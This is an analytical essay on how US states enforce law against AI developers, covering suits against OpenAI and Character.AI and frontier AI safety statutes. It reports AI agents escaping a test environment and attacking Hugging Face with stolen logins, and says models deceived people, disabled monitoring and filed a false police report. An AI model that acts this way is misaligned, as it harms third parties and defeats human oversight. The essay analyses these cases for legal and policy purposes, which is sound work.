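In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy while states were negotiating with it. Critics can reasonably count legal fees, settlements and revenue lost through the limit on minors as costs of enforcement, but not spending on computing and staff, which the company would have needed without any lawsuit. If a chatbot company earns $50 million a year and spends $70 million on computing and staff and $15 million on lawyers and settlements, the lawsuits account for $15 million of its $35 million loss. Without them it would still lose $20 million a year and would eventually run out of money.

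Character.AI had financial difficulties before the first of these suits. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired back its two founders. Character.AI began to rely more on other developers' models because training its own had become too expensive. Its management later said that users under 18 made up less than a tenth of the total, so barring them from open-ended chat probably did not cost the company most of its revenue. The lawsuits may have hastened the bankruptcy or discouraged a potential rescuer, but the timing of the bankruptcy alone is weak evidence that they caused it.

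Bankruptcy also weakens a state's threat of a financial penalty. It halts most private claims for money, and although a state may usually continue a suit to protect the public, it cannot collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy case. In a liquidation, penalties generally rank behind ordinary debts. A state negotiating with a bankrupt company therefore has more reason to ask for changes to the product than for a record penalty.

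### What two states obtained from OpenAI in 2025

California and Delaware obtained promises from OpenAI without accusing it of breaking any law. A nonprofit had controlled the company since its founding, and in 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to know that the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, would not sue to block the change.

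In September 2025, the two offices also wrote to OpenAI's board about ChatGPT's effects on children, a matter that had little to do with corporate structure (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, had just sued the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted that perfection was "impossible" but thought OpenAI should verify users' ages.

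In October 2025 both states let the plan proceed with conditions. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit can order precautions and stop the release of a model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico article, describes the agreement with California as binding.

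OpenAI had a strong reason to agree. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. A long dispute could have put $20 billion at risk, even though neither state sought a penalty. This is good evidence that delay can give officials leverage, but poor evidence about vague safety duties, because OpenAI was asking for permission.

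Some campaigners think the states accepted too little. The Economic Security Project urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and to check whether the nonprofit was providing independent oversight. The power to stop a release also could not have prevented an attack that took place the following July, because OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out.

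### Florida's ten claims

Florida has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and filed a civil suit against it. The investigation began in spring 2026, after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. It was still open in June, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Criminal liability for helping someone commit a crime usually requires an intention to help. That requirement is fairly definite, and it is difficult to meet against a company whose software answered the gunman automatically.

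British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting there, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If courts allowed such claims without deciding when a developer must report a user to the police, developers could protect themselves by reporting thousands of users who wrote something dark but meant no harm.

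Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit's ten claims differ greatly in how specifically they define a developer's duties.

| Claim | What Florida has to show | Guidance for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Children's data | OpenAI knowingly collected data from children under 13 without notice and a parent's consent | Mostly definite |
| Deception | Statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Fairly definite |
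| Negligence | OpenAI did not take "all reasonable precautions" | Depends on the jury's view of enough care |
| Unfairness | Conduct that offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious" | Little, although the state also pleads a test that weighs harms and benefits |
| Public nuisance | "Any annoyance to the community or harm to public health" | Very little |

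The remaining claims are for unconscionable practices, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. In the data claim, Florida argues that breaking the rules under a federal privacy law is unfair under Florida law, rather than enforcing the federal law directly. The federal rules make part of the broad state duty much clearer, but they still let a company use "any reasonable effort" to obtain a parent's consent.

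The vagueness objection is weaker against deception claims than against unfairness or nuisance claims, because a developer can check its own advertisements and narrow or drop any that are doubtful. It can't protect itself in a similar way from an accusation that its product is immoral or annoys the community.

However, a deception claim is only as definite as the statement it concerns. Florida objects to OpenAI's assurance that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". To decide whether that was false, a jury would have to decide what counts as safe, which is close to deciding how much care was enough. A jury could more easily judge other statements, such as advertisements that Florida alleges showed ChatGPT running a 2,000-acre farm and did not warn that it makes mistakes.

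Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the statute, a violation can be wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI had a bad purpose. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. The maximum penalty would be $200 million if a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, and $20 billion if it counted one for each of two million Floridians who had seen a misleading advertisement.

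Florida also wants Altman to pay personally. That could increase the pressure to settle, because he runs the company and would gain from a settlement that dropped the claims against him while the company paid most of the cost. The complaint lists lawyers from Keller Postman, a private firm. States often pay outside lawyers from the money they recover. If Florida has such an arrangement, the firm's lawyers may share the preference for large sums that Lemos and Minzner described in public officials.

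In September Florida asked the court for an order restricting OpenAI while the case continued. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* reports that the order would bar the company from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. It would also restrict minors' access, stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable, and bar the chatbot from mimicking human conversation to increase engagement. The last request is vague, and it is also broad because a chatbot's main function is to converse. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models and promised to add safeguards before resuming.

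### Eight suits on one day

Other states began with letters and subpoenas. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter demanding answers about the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model involved as one that OpenAI had "released", but the model escaped while OpenAI was testing it internally. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), a member of the coalition, followed the letter with a subpoena on August 24.

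Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed the October 14 suits. Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat and the other seven are Republicans. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states shared lawyers and used long identical passages, but each filed in its own courts. Together with Florida's suit, these cases put many of the same claims before nine courts. OpenAI is therefore in much the same position as Osprey facing eight states.

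According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Some of the states' evidence is specific, such as a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they allege OpenAI did not keep, and the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI claimed for its app. A court can compare the pledge with the computing power OpenAI actually devoted to that research. The states also object that ChatGPT flatters users and imitates emotion to keep them engaged. This complaint resembles their design claims against Meta, and it is much harder to say at what point a friendly chatbot becomes unlawful.

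Montana's attorney general tried to supply a standard. In Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, he argues that almost all experts agree that AI companies "must implement reasonable guardrails" against foreseeable harm. That doesn't help a developer much, because experts can agree that guardrails should be reasonable and still disagree about which ones are.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for younger users, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system could be perfect. It also wanted states to pursue policies for the whole industry.

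The timing of the suits makes a long fight expensive for OpenAI, which has delayed its sale of shares to the public until 2027. West Virginia's attorney general wrote that the company might then be worth a trillion dollars. If investors' worries about the suits lowered that value by only 1 per cent, the company's owners would lose $10 billion on paper. A settlement would not necessarily recover all of it, since investors might be worried about ChatGPT's safety rather than the trials. But OpenAI has annual revenue of more than $25 billion, according to the attorney general, so unlike Rytr it can afford to have a court decide what the law means. The eight suits were still pending in mid-November.

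### California and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped from a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They used stolen login details and a previously unknown security flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI has said the agents took dangerous actions that no human had directed.

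California sued OpenAI on November 16. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and that they sometimes deceived people or took destructive steps to finish a task, but still removed safeguards for its experiments and ran them in an environment the models could break out of. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

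Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public. The company had promised strict control, constant oversight and secure testing environments, but according to the complaint it broke its internal policies and kept testing after seeing that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks.

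California relies on general law. The complaint's heading cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It does not cite SB 53, the state's new law on frontier AI safety. SB 53 could still matter, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model in February, and that OpenAI denied the accusation.

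The allegation about constant oversight is the clearest part of the case, because OpenAI's own records should show whether people were watching the tests. The unfairness claim is less definite, but these facts make it a bad test of the critics' argument. Like Wyndham after its repeated break-ins, a company that failed to notice hundreds of escaped agents will struggle to argue that its conduct was a borderline case of reasonable care. A developer whose monitoring caught an escape within five minutes could much more plausibly say it was unsure whether its care was reasonable.

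The nuisance claim is also stronger here than it was against Johnson & Johnson, because OpenAI was running these agents itself, while Johnson & Johnson no longer controlled its drugs once it had sold them. California still has to persuade a court that the danger outweighed the social value of the testing, and judges have few precedents for that comparison.

California Attorney General Bonta has sometimes described the duty more strictly than the lawsuit does. When he served a subpoena on OpenAI in October, he announced that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility to ensure" that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks. That duty would be strict but clear. The lawsuit instead accuses OpenAI of lacking "adequate" safeguards, which leaves developers to work out what is adequate.

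The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its commercial company. As in Heron's case, the total depends on what counts as one violation. The last row covers a hypothetical case in which OpenAI's statements about safe testing reached ten million Californians.

| Unit of counting | Violations | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
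| Loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Californian who received a misleading statement | 10 million | $50 billion |

The first two totals would be trivial for OpenAI. The largest comes from the deception claim, because California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard a false statement in the encyclopedia case. The deception claim has the least vague wording but could create by far the largest exposure, as it did in New Mexico's case against Meta, so a clearer definition of "unfair" would barely reduce that risk.

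California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be hard to calculate because the company was experimenting with unreleased models and not selling the results. The requested changes to its conduct may matter more. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the company would have to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. No court had ruled on California's claims by November 17.

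### OpenAI's complaint that it is singled out

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that California had singled out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He added that OpenAI had been open about the problem and worked to correct it.

Four days before California sued OpenAI, several nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police, as well as intrusions by OpenAI's agents. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

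This makes OpenAI's statement about the industry plausible but doesn't give the company much of a legal defence. A court would want evidence that California chose OpenAI for a forbidden reason, and the unusual seriousness of the attack on Hugging Face could explain why the state started there. A failing shared across the industry also doesn't prove that every company took reasonable care. In a well-known 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, a federal appeals court held the tugboats' owner liable for not equipping them with working radios, although few tugboat companies did so. The judges reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

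OpenAI's point is stronger as a criticism of what the case can achieve. An order against one developer would not stop the others from testing dangerous models in weak environments. It could also put the company that disclosed its incidents at a disadvantage to rivals that had looked less carefully for their own. If California later obtained the same terms from Anthropic and Google, most of that objection would no longer apply.

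### Could a court forbid self-improving models?

The eight states suing OpenAI have made the most ambitious demand. They want courts to stop the company from building self-improving models if it cannot "ensure those models are aligned with human values", according to a Reuters account carried in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

Suppose an Iowa court issued an order in those words, and OpenAI then used a model to write some of the code for training its successor. Iowa could call this self-improvement, while OpenAI called it ordinary programming. They could also disagree about alignment. OpenAI might show that the model refused 99.9 per cent of harmful requests, and Iowa's expert might reply that the model had once deceived a supervisor. People also disagree about human values, and the order would not specify whose values counted. The judge would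 have no clear standard for deciding whether OpenAI had complied, which is the problem that led an appeals court to reject the FTC's order against LabMD.

A judge could avoid the argument about degree by reading "ensure" literally. Nobody can currently guarantee how an advanced model will behave, so OpenAI would have to stop building self-improving models. That order would be clearer once the judge had defined self-improvement, but the states would need to justify something close to a ban on a whole line of research. Courts usually fit an injunction to the wrong that a plaintiff has proved. False claims about ChatGPT's safety for teenagers would support an order to correct the advertising far better than an order to stop research. The nuisance claim is more closely connected to the research, but the states would have to show that the research threatened their residents.

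An Iowa judge can give orders to a company that does business in Iowa. But OpenAI does much of its research in California, and the judge would probably also hesitate to issue an order covering that research everywhere, especially if a judge in Kansas might choose different terms.

Courts could enforce narrower versions of these demands. An order could require OpenAI to cut experimental agents off from the internet, keep a person on duty during tests, and report any escape within a fixed time. It could also require approval from a named outside evaluator before a model did specified research on its successor. Florida's request for independent approval is closer to such an order than the eight states' demand is, although a judge would still need to name the evaluator and describe the tests.

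A settlement could go further than a court order, because OpenAI might agree to limits on research that no judge would impose. Demanding those limits may therefore help the states in negotiations even if they could never win them at trial. If the states later drop the demand in exchange for money and age checks, OpenAI might describe this as a concession by the states, although they would have given up something they were unlikely to get.

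### How the cases fit the five steps

| Case | Unclear duty | Choice of target | Cost of refusing | Law left undecided | Overcompliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rytr | Yes | Wide | High for a small company | Yes | Yes, on the FTC's later view |
| Character.AI | Partly | Mostly private plaintiffs | High | Mostly | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's restructuring | No duty in dispute | Limited, since OpenAI needed both states | Up to $20 billion of investment | Yes | No clear sign |
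| Florida and the eight states | Clear on data and some statements, unclear on nuisance | Wide | High, because of the share sale | Pending | No clear sign |
| California | Less important on these facts | Wide, but with a good reason | High, mainly through deception | Pending | No clear sign |

Only the Rytr case fits every step of the critics' argument, and Rytr settled by giving up a product feature, without paying any money. The suits against OpenAI have much more at stake, but the company has not yet paid the states anything to end them. If OpenAI settled all ten suits before a judge ruled on unfairness or nuisance, they would be much stronger evidence for the critics' argument. A series of rulings in contested cases would count against its fourth step.

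OpenAI's pause in training is not good evidence of overcompliance either. The company stopped after its agents had attacked another business, and it gave safety as the reason. The pause might have been sensible even if no state had sued.

Enforcement is more likely to do harm by discouraging disclosure. California's complaint relies partly on what OpenAI has published, including an October report that agents had disabled monitoring and later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the company should investigate or publish less. OpenAI was still publishing such findings after Florida sued it. But Bonta accuses the company of withholding detailed answers about its other incidents and of sending his investigators little beyond public material and redacted messages. If he is right, OpenAI may already be more willing to publish its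 own account of an incident than to give a state the records behind it.

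## What frontier AI safety laws require and who enforces them

The states suing OpenAI rely mainly on general laws that cover almost any business. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have also written laws for frontier developers. Their first bills would have let courts decide whether a developer had taken an unreasonable risk. The laws they enacted mostly require a developer to publish a safety plan, follow it, report serious incidents and describe its risks honestly.

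California's governor vetoed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as milder. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it that December after negotiating an amendment, which replaced the original text in March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the third state law built on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

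| Law | Main duty | What triggers a penalty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Protection for good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take "reasonable care" to prevent "unreasonable risks" of critical harm | A violation that causes injury, property damage or theft, or imminently threatens public safety | Attorney general | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | Good practice is "relevant but not conclusive" |
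| RAISE Act as first passed | Do not deploy a model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Any violation | Attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million | False statements count only if the developer knows they are false |
| SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework | A missing document or report, a misleading statement, or a breach of the framework | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Covers reasonable statements made in good faith |
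| RAISE Act as enacted | As in SB 53, but the framework must describe practices "in detail" | As in SB 53 | Attorney general, plus a state office for registration failures | $1 million, then $3 million | As in SB 53 |
| SB 315 | As in SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit | As in SB 53, or a missing audit | Attorney general, plus a state agency for registration failures | $1 million, then $3 million | As in SB 53 |

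### Two bills that judged the risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to keep it from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

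An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that opponents treated this as a duty to guarantee that no use of a model could ever cause a catastrophe, although the bill expressly did not require full or practical certainty. Legislators then changed the standard to "reasonable care", which was more familiar to courts but made it no clearer to developers which tests to run.

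The bill listed four factors for a judge to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of rivals with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a developer with the best protocol in the industry could still have lost.

The maximum penalty would have grown with the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing power, the state could have asked for up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, plus damages. The maximum did not depend on the harm the developer caused. A violation that destroyed a $5,000 server could in principle have carried the same maximum penalty as one that killed fifty people, although a judge could have imposed far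 less. The state could also have asked for an injunction before any harm occurred, the power that most worried Anthropic.

As first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, required "appropriate safeguards" and banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Suppose Osprey, the large developer in the settlement example, tested a model thoroughly for a year but missed its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Under a duty of reasonable care, the year of testing would be Osprey's main defence. Under New York's ban, a court would ask how dangerous it was to release the model, and the testing would help Osprey only if it had reduced the danger or if the court considered effort when deciding what was "unreasonable".

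New York's penalties were smaller than those in California's SB 1047. The California bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so for any of those models its maximum penalty for a first violation would have exceeded New York's $10 million. But New York could have collected a penalty for an unsafe release even if nobody had been hurt.

### From care to publication

Legislators dropped the general safety standard from all three laws they enacted. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, which safeguards it applies if so, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments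 with each new model. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

The state can penalise a developer that does not publish or send the required documents, does not report a serious incident, misleads people about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own framework. The law does not list carelessness as a ground for a penalty. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but the findings impose no duty.

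Suppose Osprey's framework calls for two safety tests. Osprey runs both and releases the model, which then causes a disaster that an obvious third test would have predicted. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that two tests were not enough. Under SB 53, Osprey would owe no penalty for the disaster if its framework covered the ten topics and it had followed the framework and reported everything honestly and on time.

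Developers can also easily tell whether the enacted laws apply to them. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer is one whose group earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the main penalties apply only to large developers.

The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the amendment that became the final RAISE Act, copies most of this. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that registers large developers, collects their reports and can write further rules. The office can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day.

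SB 315 adds an annual audit, starting in 2028. An earlier version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, required the auditor to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" and to describe any material departures. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer can still be penalized after passing an audit, and a bad audit gives the attorney general much of the evidence needed for a case. Penalties go into a fund for the attorney general's compliance projects, so Lemos and Minzner's worry about agencies that keep what they collect applies in Illinois, although penalties of $1 million or $3 million would tempt an office much less than Meta's billions.

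### Terms that remain open

Developers still have to interpret some general words in the enacted laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Experts could disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of such a disaster is material. The ambiguity matters less than in SB 1047, because a developer generally has to describe how it handles these risks and does not have to convince a court that it reduced them enough.

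The deadlines also depend partly on judgment. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, the period Anthropic had suggested for SB 1047. New York gives 72 hours, which Pozza, Scott and White single out as a marked departure from California's law. The 72 hours can begin when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. If an Osprey engineer notices strange activity in a log on Monday and the security team confirms an escape on Thursday, the company might already be late. All three laws allow only 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

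Legislators made the duty to report more definite by narrowing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late changes to SB 53 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. A loss of control over a model, for example, now counts as an incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the protection for statements made in good faith.

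OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under SB 53. If the attack injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion of damage, the law required a report only if a model had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law also excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, so OpenAI and the state might disagree about whether the company's tests were designed to do that. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both covered a critical failure of a developer's controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Hundreds of agents escaping from a closed environment would fit that description much more easily. SB 53's narrower definition makes it clearer to developers what they must report, but the state may not hear about the kind of incident that most worries its attorney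 general.

It is also unclear how detailed a framework has to be. Osprey could write that it will "consult outside experts where appropriate", which addresses outside evaluators but commits it to almost nothing. New York requires detail, and its new office could define by rule what counts as detailed. California gave no agency a similar power over the contents of frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. According to the report, the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. That check is weak if a framework is too vague to compare with what the company did.

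### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI classifies dangerous models and which safeguards they need. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, and therefore the law.

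*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework requires. These safeguards apply to models with a high cybersecurity risk and are meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

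The two sides disagree about whether the safeguards depend on cybersecurity risk alone or on both risk and autonomy, and about how much independence counts as long-range autonomy. A single ruling could settle the first question. On the second, OpenAI has no definitive test and relied on indirect measurements and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, it would still have to decide how much autonomy is enough, with little to guide it.

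California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. His office told Nolan only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including its new AI laws. No decision on the complaint appears to have become public since, so OpenAI and its rivals still do not know which reading of the law the state would enforce.

SB 53's good-faith protection might help OpenAI with only part of the complaint. It covers statements, so if OpenAI reasonably believed that it had followed its framework, it could say so publicly without breaking the ban on misleading statements. But failing to follow a framework is a separate violation, and the law has no exception for a developer that honestly misreads its own framework. The attorney general could consider good faith when deciding whether to sue, and a judge might consider it when assessing how severe the violation was.

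### Whether developers will promise less

Fair notice is much less of a problem when a company writes the duty itself. OpenAI chose the words in its framework, knew what its staff had meant by them, and could have changed them before the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a framework similarly, although SB 53 does not address this.

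But the law also gives developers a reason to write vaguely. Suppose Osprey can promise either to run 12 named tests before every release or to run "appropriate" tests. If it names the tests and then skips one, the state can prove a violation from Osprey's records. Under the vaguer promise, the state would have to show that running only 11 tests was inappropriate. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the vaguer promise, even if Osprey intends to run all 12 tests. The vague wording is then in the company's own document as well as the statute, and the public can't tell from either which tests Osprey will run.

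SB 1047 addressed this directly. It would have required a protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had met them. That clause was meant to prevent disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 1047 also kept the general duty of reasonable care, so a developer could not have escaped liability by promising little. SB 53 includes neither the requirement for clear protocols nor the general duty of care.

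Cautious classification can create a similar problem. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk although, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. This exposed OpenAI to the accusation that it had left out the safeguards that go with the label. If it had waited for better evidence, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker complaint. A developer might therefore classify its next model as high-risk only when it is certain.

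A developer can also lower its standards openly. Under SB 53, it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not need approval. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirements as very low for this reason. A company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change the plan rather than break it.

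There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has made frameworks weaker. Months before it passed, a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's April 2025 revision "isn't much of a commitment" because it said so little about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. OpenAI notes that many of its precautions also address smaller harms, but the comparison shows how much freedom a company has in choosing which harms to prioritize.

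The penalty itself is probably too small to change what large developers promise. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue, and OpenAI takes in at least 50 times as much as that company. Customers, investors and employees may also want a detailed framework. A developer faces a much greater risk if a state can use a broken promise as evidence in a consumer protection case.

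### Bills in Congress

According to Reuters, senators were negotiating a "duty of care" in September 2026. It was closer to SB 1047, but had no reported equivalent of that bill's four factors. The commerce secretary could have asked a developer for proof of reasonable steps before anything went wrong. The developer would then have had to decide whether to argue with the same department that would judge its next answer.

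By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals would create different kinds of uncertainty for developers.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. One of its central terms is "imminent catastrophic risk". This is narrower than SB 1047's "unreasonable risk", because "imminent" would not naturally cover a danger that might appear after two more years of research. But the term does not specify how likely the catastrophe has to be. If government testers thought a model had a 2 per cent chance of helping someone cause an epidemic within a month, officials and the developer could still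 disagree about whether 2 per cent was high enough to qualify.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would largely solve the problem of notice, since a developer would learn the government's answer before it acted. But the power to delay a release would give officials a different kind of leverage. If Osprey expected to earn $20 million a day from a new model, a 60-day delay would make it lose, or at least postpone, $1.2 billion in sales, and it might accept almost any condition to avoid that. California and Delaware had similar leverage over OpenAI's restructuring. The pressure on developers would therefore depend on the Act's deadlines, how easily a developer could appeal, and how clearly the Act defined a safe model.

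The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If developers were liable however careful they had been, the rule would be strict but fairly clear. It fits the OpenAI case well, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company without instructions from any human. Under strict liability, OpenAI could not have defended itself by pointing to the quality of its testing environment.

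Other cases would be harder. If a customer told Osprey's agent to collect prices from a rival's website, and the agent made so many requests that the site crashed, the customer intended the requests but not the crash. A court would have to decide whether that made the action unintended. The amount of damage would also remain hard to predict under strict liability. But a developer would know that it had to pay in a clear case, and would gain less by spending millions of dollars on experts to argue about reasonable care.

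### Why general law keeps the pressure on

A clear safety law does little to reduce settlement pressure if officials can sue over the same conduct under a broader law. SB 1047, SB 53, SB 315 and both versions of the RAISE Act contain nearly the same clause, which makes their duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". A developer that complies with SB 53 can still face claims for unfair practices, negligence or public nuisance.

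Officials have used these other laws even when frontier safety was the main concern. A group of State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and suggested that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Most states have no frontier safety law. California has one, but it has sued OpenAI under its general laws.

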